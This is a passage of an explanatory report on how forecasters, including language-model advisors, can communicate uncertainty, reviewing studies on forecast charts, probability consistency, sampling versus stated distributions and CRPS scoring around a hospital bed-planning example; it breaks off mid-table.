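Showing several forecasts together can reveal a shape that a summary hides. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, tested this with climate forecasts to 2099. Their first experiment, with 440 people after exclusions, used forecasts from 22 climate models and three artificial sets, one following a bell curve, one evenly spread, and one with two clusters. Participants saw all 22 lines, nine representative lines, a 95% interval, or a 95% interval with a 50% interval inside it. They then chose the picture that best matched the set's overall shape.

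People who saw 22 lines chose correctly more often than people who saw intervals, for all four shapes. The largest lead was 64 percentage points, over people who saw the double interval when the forecasts were evenly spread. Nine lines usually helped too, but less reliably. People who saw intervals tended to choose the bell curve when the forecasts didn't follow one, especially if they saw the double interval.

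Part of this lead may come from the answer options, which were also drawn as bundles of lines, so someone who had just looked at 22 lines could match one picture to another. When Zou and colleagues asked about the year 2099 alone, with the options drawn as marks along a strip, the advantage was smaller and less certain. With two clusters, nine lines did no better than intervals on that question. People who saw intervals were also worse at recognising a real bell curve, so the intervals seem to have hidden the shape as well as suggesting the wrong one.

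The advisor should say whether each line is a different model's best estimate or one possible winter drawn from a single model. This matters for the hospital because its forecast has two humps. Like the forecasts in the Bank's dot plot, the models' estimates can be close together and all wrong, for example if every model is built on the assumption that the neighbouring hospital stays open.

Participants also treated the furthest visible mark as the realistic maximum, so those who saw intervals accepted a lower maximum than those who saw lines. A second experiment, with 796 people after exclusions, varied the thickness or opacity of nine lines to show how well each represented the full set. People could generally still recognise the shape. But in one condition with very faint outer lines, the share who accepted the higher maximum fell by 23 percentage points when the forecasts had two clusters.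 Few people had trouble seeing the lines, so they apparently took faint lines to mean less plausible outcomes. If an advisor draws its worst forecast faintly to avoid alarm, the manager may disregard it.

### After the forecast misses

An advisor might hesitate to admit doubt for fear that the reader could stop listening. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, notes that some evidence supports this fear, while other evidence suggests that admitting uncertainty can increase confidence. The second Bank of England experiment by McMahon and colleagues shows that the effect can depend on whether the forecast has already missed.

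Its roughly 1,600 observations came from about 800 people in the UK, who each did the exercise twice, once with a single-line forecast and once with a fan chart. They said what inflation they expected over the next three years at four points: before seeing the central bank's forecast, after seeing it, after learning how far it had missed in the first year, and after seeing an updated forecast.

Before the miss, 65% of people had expectations for the third year within half a percentage point of the bank's, and the bank's forecast raised that share to 90%. The miss brought it back down to 65%, and the updated forecast raised it only to 84%.

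The table shows how the fan chart changed the average distance between people's third-year expectations and the bank's forecast. A negative number means people with the fan chart stayed closer to the forecast.

| Moment | Effect of the fan chart, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before any miss | +0.03 |
| After any miss | −0.01 (not significant) |
| After a miss that moved inflation away from the third-year forecast | −0.05 |
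| After a large miss of that kind | −0.12 |
| After a large upward miss of that kind | −0.25 |

McMahon and colleagues conclude that the fan chart's benefit is about five times as large as its initial drawback, but that holds only for the worst misses. Averaged over all the misses in the experiment, the fan chart made no significant difference, so its value depends on how often bad misses happen and how much damage they do. Most of the advantage also disappeared after the updated forecast, when the difference was 0.04 points and not significant even for the worst misses. Outside an experiment, though, people who have lost faith in a forecaster may never look at the next forecast.

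Fan charts also gave people a slightly more realistic sense of the uncertainty. Participants had to choose bounds that would "almost certainly include the true value", but their ranges were far too narrow. The middle half of past inflation rates spanned 1.25 points, and 65% to 75% of participants gave a narrower range than that. If inflation followed a bell curve, a range with even a 90% chance of containing it would be about 3 points wide. Before the miss, people who saw the single line gave ranges of about 1 point on average. Fan charts widened these by 0.07 points overall, and 90% fans by about 0.12. Narrower ranges earned more money when they contained the outcome, so some people may have gambled on purpose, but that can't explain why fan charts widened the ranges.

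People shown a 70% fan chart stuck with the bank's forecast after a miss about as much as people shown a 90% one. McMahon and colleagues take this to mean that credibility depends more on acknowledging uncertainty than on measuring it precisely. This suggests that an advisor could protect its reputation with a band of almost any width, so the manager's continued trust is poor evidence that the band was right.

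### When nobody knows the probability

The economist Charles Manski has long urged governments to report uncertainty with their forecasts. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, he argues that people widely recognised the pandemic's uncertainties in words but had not measured them well enough to make useful predictions about policy. Some critics think it is a mistake to quantify this much uncertainty.

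In *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, an essay on another of Manski's papers, Recht (2026) objects that only a couple of the many sources of uncertainty Manski lists can be quantified. In practice, Recht writes, a call to report uncertainty becomes a call for error bars. The probabilities attached to error bars depend on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and the forecaster can't put error bars around that chain. An interval may also mainly protect the forecaster, because it is harder to prove wrong than a single number. Recht thinks people would rather know what to do if the forecaster's story is wrong and how they will recover.

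Recht remarks that a good engineer will just double the error bars. This adds little to the cost of a bolt, but it would be expensive for the hospital. Doubling the distance from the median to the upper end of the 90% interval would raise the number of beds staffed from 157 to 210. If the original distribution was right and a missing bed costs nineteen times as much as a spare one, this would raise the average cost by about 70%.

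Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that when an expert gives a probability, most listeners assume a well-understood procedure produced it, as with rain forecasts or the odds of surgery. Valentine imagines a financial advisor who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere, because the number had seemed to come from a calculation.

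Valentine considers four ways around this and finds a drawback in each. The speaker can explain that no good model exists before giving a number, but others tend to leave the explanation out when they quote the number. Vague words don't convey the estimate. Survey results are accurate but don't give the speaker's own view. Declining to give a number conveys almost nothing.

Still, the manager has to decide whether to open the ward. Leaving it closed makes sense only if the chance of needing it is low enough, so refusing to estimate the chance doesn't avoid the judgment. Vague words can hide that judgment from the people who most need to check it. Spiegelhalter recounts that in 1961 President Kennedy's military advisers gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, but the report that reached Kennedy called this "a fair chance".

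Spiegelhalter agrees with Recht that probabilities rest on judgments and doubtful assumptions. Spiegelhalter thinks there is usually no true probability to estimate outside quantum physics and a few well-controlled settings such as lotteries. But people can test such judgments against what happens, and a conclusion can hold even if an assumption behind it is false. A British trial with more than 6,000 COVID-19 patients found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among those on ventilators. The analysis falsely assumed that patients in the same group had the same risk, but the effect was too large for this to matter. If the result had been weaker, the researchers would have had to try other assumptions.

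The hospital's advisor can do the same for the ward. If the ward costs 10% of the loss it prevents, it is worth opening when the chance of a new strain is above 32%. If it costs 5%, the break-even chance is 16%. The manager only needs to know whether the chance is likely to be above the break-even point, not whether 25% is exactly right. This works even when nobody can agree on a probability for the strain, but it assumes that the bed forecast for flu winters is right.

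### What to disclose about method and record

An advisor should correct any error it can measure before it talks about confidence. If only 79% of outcomes have fallen within its 90% intervals, it should widen the intervals rather than add a warning and leave the manager to do the arithmetic. A separate statement is more useful for doubts the advisor can't measure, such as whether the past 16 winters are a good guide to the next one.

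An advisor can tell the manager briefly where a number came from and how uncertain it is: "The 25% comes from four new strains in 16 winters, so 10% or 40% would also be reasonable." It should add which figures came from data, which from a model and which from judgment. If an AI advisor produced the 25% without any count or calculation, it should say so. A language model also may not be able to report accurately the distribution it holds, which is a separate problem.

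Rounding helps too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* points out that numbers can imply more precision than the speaker intended. "About 8%" describes a chance estimated from 16 winters better than "7.7%" does.

*Advice for the government on communicating uncertainty* (2022) praises a chart by Amanda Cox that shows a track record by drawing past budget forecasts as lines next to what happened. It says many agencies could calculate their past errors but don't show them, or report them separately in units that few people can judge. It also suggests using past revisions to estimate how much a new figure might be revised. The hospital's advisor could plot each September forecast against that winter's actual peak, and add how much its September forecasts had usually changed by December.

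One hospital's record is short, however. An advisor whose 90% intervals contain only 75% of outcomes in the long run would still capture at least 14 of 16 peaks (88%) about one time in five. Results from many hospitals and years would be more convincing. Developers also replace AI models often, and last year's record is only partial evidence about a new model, so the advisor should say which model made the forecasts.

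None of this fully meets Recht's request for a plan in case the story is wrong. The advisor can come closer by naming the assumptions that would make the forecast useless if they failed, and saying what to do if they fail. For example, it could tell the manager, "This forecast assumes that the neighbouring hospital stays open. If it closes, expect up to 60 more patients and call the private clinic." The manager can act on this without knowing how likely the closure is.

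## What changes when the advisor talks and can be asked again?

A manager who can question the advisor in November doesn't need every number in September. When the health ministry makes its offer, the manager can ask for the chance of needing more than 150 beds. When the laboratory confirms a new strain, the manager can ask again, and the advisor can do the conditional probability arithmetic that most readers get wrong.

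A written message that covered five thresholds under every combination of four yes/no events, such as a new strain or a strike, would need 80 probabilities. In a conversation, the manager can ask for the one that matters that day instead of reading them all.

### Hearing a forecast

Some assistants answer aloud, and a listener can't glance back at a number. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) compared speech, text and charts in another version of the road-salting task. Salt cost $1,000 and an unsalted freeze cost $3,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 33%. The text gave the night's most likely low, a range with a 50% chance of containing the actual low, the full range of possible lows, and which way the forecast leaned. In the speech version, a synthetic voice read out the same information. The chart was either a density plot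 or a quantile dotplot with 20 dots.

In the first experiment, 109 people each used one format for 12 decisions. Most decisions were right in every format, but listeners were more likely than people who saw a chart to leave the roads unsalted when they should have salted them. Listeners started salting only when the most likely low was about half a degree Fahrenheit below the best cutoff. The forecasts had a standard deviation of about one degree, so listeners in effect waited until the chance of freezing was about 50%. Someone who remembered only the most likely temperature would do about the same. People who saw a chart started salting close to the best cutoff, and people who read text were nearly as close.

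Listeners also rated their forecasts as more trustworthy, by 6% to 14% compared with charts and 9% to 17% compared with text. A second experiment, with 396 people, again found more trust in speech than in charts, but no significant evidence that speech led to riskier decisions (p = 0.136).

*Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) then tested six synthetic voices on 218 people. Everyone saw a density plot, but the text and speech groups' plot had no temperature axis, so they had to rely on the words. Speech again led to more risky decisions than the chart, but also to more overcautious ones. The temperature at which people started salting didn't differ significantly between formats. Speech therefore seems to have made decisions more erratic, not consistently bolder. Listeners were still more confident than people who read the same words (85.5 against 82.4, on a scale from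 50 to 100), though this time they didn't trust the forecast significantly more.

Difficulty remembering the numbers is a likely reason. The recording gave five temperatures in about 30 seconds. Listeners could replay it without penalty, but they played it only once in 69% of cases, and only 12 people wrote the numbers down.

Neither the text nor the speech gave the chance of freezing, the one number the decision required. A spoken forecast that included it might do much better. Hedges such as "might" and a slower, lower voice had little consistent effect on decisions in these experiments, so they are poor substitutes for a stated probability.

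### Knowing what to ask

A manager who hears only "about 104 beds" has no particular reason to ask about a flu strain. Follow-up questions help people who already suspect that something is missing, but the people who most need to hear about the tail may not know it exists.

People also tend not to check an answer that looks finished. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, asked 20 people with no training in data visualization to make charts with ChatGPT. Across 60 sessions and 178 charts, participants tried to verify the data or the method only three times, although several had told the researchers that they didn't fully trust ChatGPT.

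An advisor can help by suggesting what to look into. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of language models, who wanted to see the most doubtful parts of a long answer first, with details available on request. The researchers then built a tool that ranks doubtful passages, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it.

Eighteen people tried the tool and could make up to five checks on each answer. With the tool, they wasted an average of 0.13 checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 when each sentence had only a label of low, medium or high support. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29, but their judgments of what was correct were not significantly more accurate. Thirteen of the 18 said the tool helped them notice details they would otherwise have taken for granted, and ten said it helped them decide what to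 ask or look for.

The drawback is that people may ignore whatever the tool does not point out. One participant in Mei and colleagues' study said they would never have checked an error in an unmarked sentence. If the hospital's advisor suggests asking only about the flu, the manager may never ask what happens if the neighbouring hospital closes.

### Two answers that can't both be right

Suppose the manager asks in October how likely a peak above 150 beds is, and the advisor makes a fresh judgment and answers 8%. A week later, the finance director asks about the flu in a separate chat. The advisor answers that a new strain has a 25% chance of arriving and that, if it does, the chance of a peak above 150 beds is 45%.

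Each answer sounds reasonable, but 25% of 45% is about 11%, so flu winters alone would contribute more than the 8% the manager heard for all winters. If a temporary ward costs 10% of the loss it prevents, then going by the answers they heard, the manager should leave it closed and the finance director should open it.

The answers break the law of total probability:

P(above 150) = P(strain) × P(above 150 | strain) + P(no strain) × P(above 150 | no strain).

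*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven language models on this rule. Two of the most capable stayed within about 2 percentage points of it on average. That is close enough for many purposes, but 2 points is more than three times the hospital's 0.57% chance of a peak above 180 beds. Some of the other models' contradictions persisted when the researchers reworded the questions, so averaging repeated answers would not remove them.

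Contradictory probabilities also allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of someone who assigns a 60% chance to one outcome and a 50% chance to the only alternative. That person should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that is certain to return 1.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) put 14 related questions to GPT-OSS-120B for each of 100 stock-date pairs. In 48 of the 100 cases, the answers contradicted each other enough that a bettor could have locked in a profit of at least 0.1% of the stake, and in six the profit could have been at least 1%. The contradictions were common but mostly small, and their size varied across the 15 models tested.

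An advisor could check its own answers before sending them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists rules that related forecasts should satisfy. For example, the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and a peak above 160 beds can't be more likely than a peak above 150. Such checks would catch the hospital's contradiction, but they wouldn't show whether the 8%, the 25% or the 45% was wrong. The manager may also have acted on one of those numbers before the contradiction was caught.

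### One stored forecast behind every answer

A safer method is to make the forecast once, store it, and compute every answer from it. In September, the hospital's advisor could draw and save a joint sample of 10,000 winters. The table shows the counts that the advisor's distribution implies.

| Question | Improvised answer | Winters in the stored sample | Computed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a new strain? | 25% | 2,500 of 10,000 | 25% |
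| How likely is a peak above 150 beds? | 8% | 771 of 10,000 | 7.7% |
| How likely is it if the strain arrives? | 45% | 771 of 2,500 | 31% |

The computed answers can't conflict, because the same 771 winters appear in each of the last two rows. The manager and the finance director get matching figures even if they ask months apart, as long as both chats use the same file.

A random set of 10,000 winters would usually contain about 720 to 820 with a peak above 150. An advisor that stored one such set might answer 7.4% or 8.1% instead of 7.7%, but it would give the same answer every time. If it drew 1,000 new winters for each question, two answers to the same question would differ by about one percentage point on average.

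The file can also answer questions that nobody thought of in September. If the neighbouring hospital closes and sends 60 patients at the peak, the advisor can add 60 to every row and find that the chance of needing more than 150 beds becomes 88%. If the manager asks about a strike, the advisor has to estimate how likely one is in each kind of winter. It should add that estimate as a new column to the existing rows, because drawing a new set of winters would slightly change all the earlier answers.

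A table of quantiles is smaller and easier to inspect, but a table for beds alone gives no information about the flu. The advisor could instead store a small simulation, which can generate more winters when someone asks about a rare event. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to build one from an ordinary description of a situation. A language model identifies the hidden causes, the evidence and the quantities of interest, and writes a program that links them. Running the program gives the probabilities.

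Letting the model compute seems to help in general. Filbry and colleagues found that language models generally broke Bayes' rule when they revised their beliefs, but did far better when they could reason at length and run code.

A simulation may not make the forecast more accurate. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people who had won prizes for building forecasting bots. Some had tried random simulations or explicit probability models and found too little improvement to justify keeping them. One of the most successful called complexity "unintuitively bad". Their contest scored the accuracy of each forecast, so consistent answers to related questions probably added little to their scores. Consistency matters more in a hospital because several people may act on different parts of the same forecast.

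A stored forecast also has to change when the advisor learns something. If a laboratory confirms the strain, the advisor can switch to the 2,500 winters with that strain. If a study shows that the vaccine works poorly, the advisor needs a new set of winters with a new date, and should tell the manager which figures have changed and why. Without a stored forecast, a manager who hears 8% in September and 11% in November can't tell whether the advisor has learned something or made up both figures on the spot.

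The advisor can still misread the question. Two participants in Lee and colleagues' study got nearly identical charts of film budgets and earnings that showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other. The advisor could make the same mistake with the hospital's file. The average peak is 140 beds in winters with the new strain and 100 in winters without it, but the peaks of the winters with the strain add up to less (350,000 beds against 750,000) because there are fewer of them. So the advisor's answer should state what it computed, for example "in 31% of winters with the new strain, the busiest day needs more than 150 beds".

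### Marking the doubtful parts

A chatbot's answer usually contains several claims, some less certain than others. The advisor might be sure how many beds the hospital used last winter but unsure how likely a new strain is. It could give one confidence figure for the whole answer, one for each step of the reasoning, or one for each word.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these options with 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model. The model was wrong on half of the questions. One group saw a single bar for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a number for each argument. A third saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red, and a fourth saw it unmarked.

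| Marking | Questions on which people clicked a source link | Agreement with the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 67% | 66% |
| Whole answer | no significant change | 66% | 62% |
| Each step | 32% | 67% | 65% |
| Each word | no significant change | 73% | 65% |

People who saw a figure for each step also searched the web less often, on 25% of questions instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. That would be useful if the figures were reliable, but language models are often overconfident about wrong answers. The reduced checking did not significantly lower accuracy or save time.

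Marking each word raised agreement with the model, although one might expect red shading to make people more wary. The differences may be partly due to the designs, since a bar, a diagram and coloured text differ in more than level of detail.

Word-level marking seems especially unsuitable for a forecast. In this experiment, each word's shading came from the probability the model gave that word as it wrote. If the hospital's advisor shaded "157" in "a 5% chance of needing more than 157 beds", the colour would show that the model had given that number a low probability, but a manager could easily think it meant that 157 beds might not be enough. It seems better to mark the one assumption that matters most and name a way to check it, for example by suggesting the manager ask the regional laboratory about the 25%.

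### Charts made on request

A conversational advisor can draw a chart on request, but the chart may be bad. Of the 178 charts in the study by Lee and colleagues, 22 were unusable and another 20 were barely usable. ChatGPT didn't identify any of these 42 as a problem, though in 30 cases it offered an optional improvement. Participants tried 16 times to remove clutter from a chart and failed 11 times. One complained that a small adjustment had "completely wrecked the entire chart".

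Participants nevertheless rated their satisfaction at 3.9 out of 5. They wrote down 11 factually wrong conclusions. Ten came from charts with design problems, and participants had copied none of them from ChatGPT's interpretations.

A hospital's advisor can run a tested program that turns the stored winters into a quantile dotplot, changing only the threshold or condition the manager asks about. It has little reason to design a chart from scratch each time, even though newer models probably draw better charts than older ones.

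The manager might also want to see individual winters. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar choice for text in *Beyond One Output*. They sampled many answers from a language model to the same prompt, such as descriptions of a fantasy monster, and showed them either as a plain list or as a graph that merges shared words, where each answer is a path through the graph.

When people had to judge which of two sets of answers was more varied, their accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the graph than with the list. The list worked better for questions about a single set, such as which name appeared most often (by 6 points), and for identifying specific differences between two sets (by 10 points). Most participants liked the idea of having both.

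These results may not carry over from stories to simulated winters, which are easier to summarise. But they fit a sensible approach, in which the manager uses a chart to see the spread and opens a few rows to find out what a winter with 160 beds would involve.

### A layered answer for the hospital

The advisor can put the most useful parts of the forecast in its first message and keep the rest in the file:

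> I expect the busiest day of this winter to need about 104 beds, with a 90% chance that it will need between 85 and 157. There is about an 8% chance (one winter in 13) that it will need more than 150. Nearly all of that risk comes from new flu strains, which have arrived in four of the past 16 winters. If one arrives this winter, I expect the busiest day to need about 140 beds, with a 31% chance of more than 150. You can ask me for a chart, the chance of exceeding any other number of beds, or the number to staff given your costs.

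The central value and the range have the best support. In the Bank of England experiment, showing uncertainty didn't stop people from finding the central forecast. In the weather experiments, a plain sentence prevented people from mistaking a range for a daily high and low. No experiment described here tested this exact combination of sentences.

The earlier road-salt experiment gives some support for stating the chance of the event that matters. Choosing 150 beds as the threshold is a judgment about what the manager is likely to face. A hospital that already has 170 beds would need a higher one.

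The case for the flu paragraph is that the manager can't calculate the 31% from the forecast of beds alone. We don't know whether busy managers would remember the paragraph and use it in November.

The offer at the end has the weakest support. The people Mei and colleagues interviewed wanted details on request, but listeners in Stokes and colleagues' experiments seldom replayed a free recording. In the wildfire experiment, many people who had to pay one cent for another forecast didn't buy it. The advisor should assume that some managers will never ask a second question, so it mentions the tail and the flu before making the offer.

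If the manager is listening instead of reading, the full message probably contains too many numbers. The advisor could say, "Expect about 104 beds, but one winter in 13 needs more than 150, nearly always because of a new flu strain," and send the rest in writing.

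## Can a language model state the distribution it holds?

A stored forecast keeps the advisor's answers consistent, but if the advisor is a language model, someone first has to get the forecast out of it. The hospital could ask the same question many times and collect the answers, or ask once for the probabilities. The two methods often give different distributions, and both can differ from what later happens.

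### Sampled answers, written probabilities and events

Suppose the hospital asks a model in 100 separate chats whether a new flu strain will arrive this winter, and the model answers "no" every time. When the hospital asks for a probability, the model writes 25%. New strains have arrived in four of the past 16 winters.

All 100 answers were "no", so anyone who used them as a forecast distribution would put the chance of a new flu strain at zero. This doesn't prove the model is overconfident, because a model that always gives the most likely answer would also output "no" 100 times.

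A model's written probabilities can therefore differ from the answers it gives, and either can differ from how often events happen. The overly narrow intervals that Qin and Andriushchenko found didn't match events, but their test doesn't show whether those intervals matched the answers the models would have given if asked repeatedly.

Researchers can also skip the sampling and read the probabilities that a model computes for each possible next word. These depend on how the prompt is worded. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation", then 20% and 40% after the wording changes. The most likely phrase is different, but the total probability for urgent care is still 60%.

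That 60% still has to be corrected before it can be read as the chance that the patient needs urgent care. Dixon fits the correction on cases with known probabilities, and it might turn 60% into 51%. In experiments with two models on text about the US economy, probabilities derived from the models' wording did better than the percentages the models wrote when asked. The derived probabilities changed little when Dixon paraphrased the prompt, but the order of the evidence still affected them.

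### Writing 70/30 and answering 100/0

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with a 70% chance and B with a 30% chance. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they asked it to write out the distribution instead, it wrote 70% and 30%.

Error is the share of probability in the wrong place, so a model that always answers A when A should have a 70% probability has an error of 0.30. Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 for sampled answers and 0.03 for written distributions. None of seven changes to the prompt, including step-by-step reasoning, brought the sampling error below 0.43. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

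Software settings can't fix this. Raising the "temperature" setting makes a model's answers more random, but on some tasks GPT-4o's top answer was more than a million times as likely as the next. Bringing those two answers to a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the maximum is 2.

These tasks made it easy to write the right distribution because the prompt contained it. The fairer test used 100 opinion survey questions, for which GPT-4o had to estimate how people answer. When it answered as 100 people of different ages, incomes and politics, its pooled answers differed from the real distribution by 0.46, compared with 0.22 when it was asked once for the whole distribution.

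*BehaviorBench* (2026), a test of models on behavioural science tasks, also found that most general-purpose models came closer to human answers when they wrote the distribution than when they were sampled. The main exceptions were models built to imitate human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it wrote the distribution.

How developers train chatbots is part of the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that this can put most of the probability on a single answer. If only the right answer earns a reward, the model does best by always giving the answer most likely to be right.

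Jang and colleagues measured the effect at each published training stage of one model, OLMo-2. Its sampling error was 0.24 before any instruction training and rose at each of the three later stages, reaching 0.44 at the last. Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause, because the error also grew in a model whose developers describe no such training.

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes this choice for survey questions. A model's next-word probabilities match its behaviour but are too concentrated, while the distributions it writes out capture the shape of a group's opinions but may not match its behaviour. For a forecast, the written distribution looks like the better starting point, though Dixon's results suggest that next-word probabilities are also worth having if there are enough past cases to correct them.

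### The masked-word test

It is easy to compare a written percentage with a set of samples. It is harder with a sentence such as "probably about 100 beds, but perhaps 140 if a new strain arrives". Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, developed a test for such summaries, mostly at Apple. Their idea is that a good summary tells a reader as much about the model's next answer as a pile of its actual answers would:

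P(next answer | summary) = P(next answer | samples).

A second language model plays the reader. In one example, the question is who was the first prime minister of Australia.

1. The model under test answers the question 50 times. It also writes a summary, which gives Edmund Barton a 70% chance and mentions Andrew Fisher and "Edmund Deakin" as alternatives.
2. The model answers once more, and the researchers hide one word: "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901."
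3. The second model reads the summary and gives a probability for each word that could fill the gap. Here it gives Barton 70% and Deakin 28%.
4. The second model reads the 50 answers instead and fills the same gap. Now it gives Barton 78% and Deakin 18%.
5. The researchers measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Here about 10 percentage points would have to move from one word to others to make them equal.

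Kirchhof and colleagues repeat this for each informative word in 50 further answers, on 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The score is the average distance, so lower is better. They flatten the probabilities before measuring each distance so that synonyms matter less. A summary that left out Deakin would make the second model give Barton too much probability, and one that added an invented candidate would lower the probability of both.

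The score was validated on pairs of summaries in which the better one was already known. It was higher for good summaries than for ones with altered facts in 98.8% of cases, and higher for complete summaries than for accurate ones that left out some possibilities and details in 93.2%. A language model asked to rate the summaries did well on altered facts (98.3%) but no better than chance on missing possibilities (47.3%). The score also agreed with the majority of five human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

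The score is weaker on exact probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, where the researchers could calculate how good each summary was, a language model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the correct ranking on individual questions, compared with 0.65 for the score. The test also suits words better than numbers because it treats two words as either the same or different. If the hidden word is "104", "105" is as wrong as "140".

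### Alternatives the model would never have given

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models. The table shows four of them, with scores in thousandths.

| Model | One ordinary answer | Summary written after reasoning | Summary of 20 of its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model | 93 | 96 | 85 |

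When the models had to summarise their possible answers unaided, they generally did no better than if they had given a single answer, though a few small models gained a point or two. A single answer is hard to beat because models often repeat the same answer. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, gave the same answer every time on half of the questions. Nearly all the models improved when they were shown their own samples. The gains look small, but people who summarised one model's samples did no better than the model did (90 against 88).

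The unaided summaries were in the right format but didn't match the model's answers. In one case, a model gave 1988 as the year of the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition in all ten printed answers, but its summary listed 1986 as a possible year. In another, ten answers gave ten different founding dates for a Colombian town, between 1616 and 1886. The summary gave two dates in 1679, a year that appeared in none of the ten answers.

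Kirchhof and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B's summary offered several possibilities in about two-thirds of cases when its answers agreed with one another, and in about 85% when they disagreed. The amount of hedging in a summary is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's answers vary.

The extra possibilities can still be useful. The correct answer appeared in 71% of single answers, 74% of summaries written after reasoning and 76% of summaries based on samples, as graded by a language model. The summaries written after reasoning matched the tested model's own answers less well than a single answer did, but they included the correct answer slightly more often. If training has made a model's answers too uniform, a summary that covers more possibilities than the model's samples could be closer to reality, but it would score worse on the masked-word test. Kirchhof and colleagues say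 they designed their score to measure faithfulness to the model's own answers, not truth.

This also explains an apparent conflict with *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025), which found that forcing DeepSeek R1-32B to reason at length before answering greatly improved its stated confidence. Podolak and Verma compared that confidence with whether the model's answers were correct, and did not ask it to describe all the answers it might have given.

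Fine-tuning did not teach a model to summarise its own distribution either. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries it had written from its own samples. Its score (lower is better) improved from 93 to 87 on the training questions, but only from 94 to 93 on new questions of the same kind. They concluded that it had memorised particular summaries. This was one small model, and a larger one might learn more. All 20 models tested date from 2024 or 2025 and none was a leading commercial system, so today's best models may do better unaided.

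For now, the safer method is to give the model its own samples, though this took two to three times as long as generating a single answer. Using more than about 40 samples did not improve results further on trivia questions. A forecast may need more, because small samples often miss rare outcomes.

### Scoring a whole distribution of beds

For numbers, a score should take into account how far each value is from the outcome. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a test of language models on real-world quantities, uses this definition:

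CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

Here F is the forecast's cumulative probability and y is the outcome. The term in braces is 0 below the outcome and 1 from there upwards, which is the cumulative curve of someone who knew the outcome. The score is the squared gap between the two curves, added up over all numbers of beds, so lower is better. *OpenEstimate* divides a model's score by that of a simple statistical estimate from a small sample, which shows how the model's knowledge compares with having that much data.

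For a set of samples, the same score is

average distance from the samples to the outcome − half the average distance between samples,

where the second average includes each sample's distance of zero from itself. Suppose a model gives three samples, 95, 105 and 140 beds, and the peak turns out to be 140. The distances to the outcome are 45, 35 and 0, which average 26.7. The distances between samples average 20, and half of that is 10, so the score is 16.7. If the peak is 100 instead, the score is 16.7 − 10, or 6.7.

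A point forecast has no spread, so its score is just the absolute error (*Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition*, 2026). A forecast of 104 beds scores 4 in the ordinary winter, when the peak is 100, and 36 in the bad one, when the peak is 140. It scores better than the three samples in the ordinary winter but much worse in the bad one. If a quarter of winters peaked at 140 and the rest at 100, the samples would score 9.2 on average and the point forecast 12.

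CRPS is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. The table shows the averages for the hospital's full forecast distribution, assuming that distribution is right.

| Forecast | Average CRPS |
|---|---|
| The hospital's distribution | 11.5 |
| A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation | 12.0 |
| A bell curve that ignores the flu | 13.0 |
| The single number 104 | 15.6 |

The second forecast puts the probability of a peak above 180 beds at about a ninth of its true value, yet its score is only 4% worse. Training on CRPS therefore strongly rewards a model for reporting some spread but only weakly rewards it for getting the far tail right. A hospital concerned about a peak above 180 beds would have to test that probability separately.

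### Rewarding the samples as a set

Ordinary training for numeric answers rewards each sample separately, for instance with its negative squared error. If a quarter of winters peaked at 140 beds and the rest at 100, an answer of 110 would earn the best average reward. Training would push every sample towards 110, and the samples would lose the spread between winters.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, published a method in May that rewards each sample for what it adds to the set:

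reward = CRPS of the set without the sample − CRPS of the whole set.

The table works this out for the three samples above.

| Sample | Reward if the peak is 100 | Reward if the peak is 140 | Average reward | Average squared-error reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | +7.1 | −7.9 | +3.3 | −525 |
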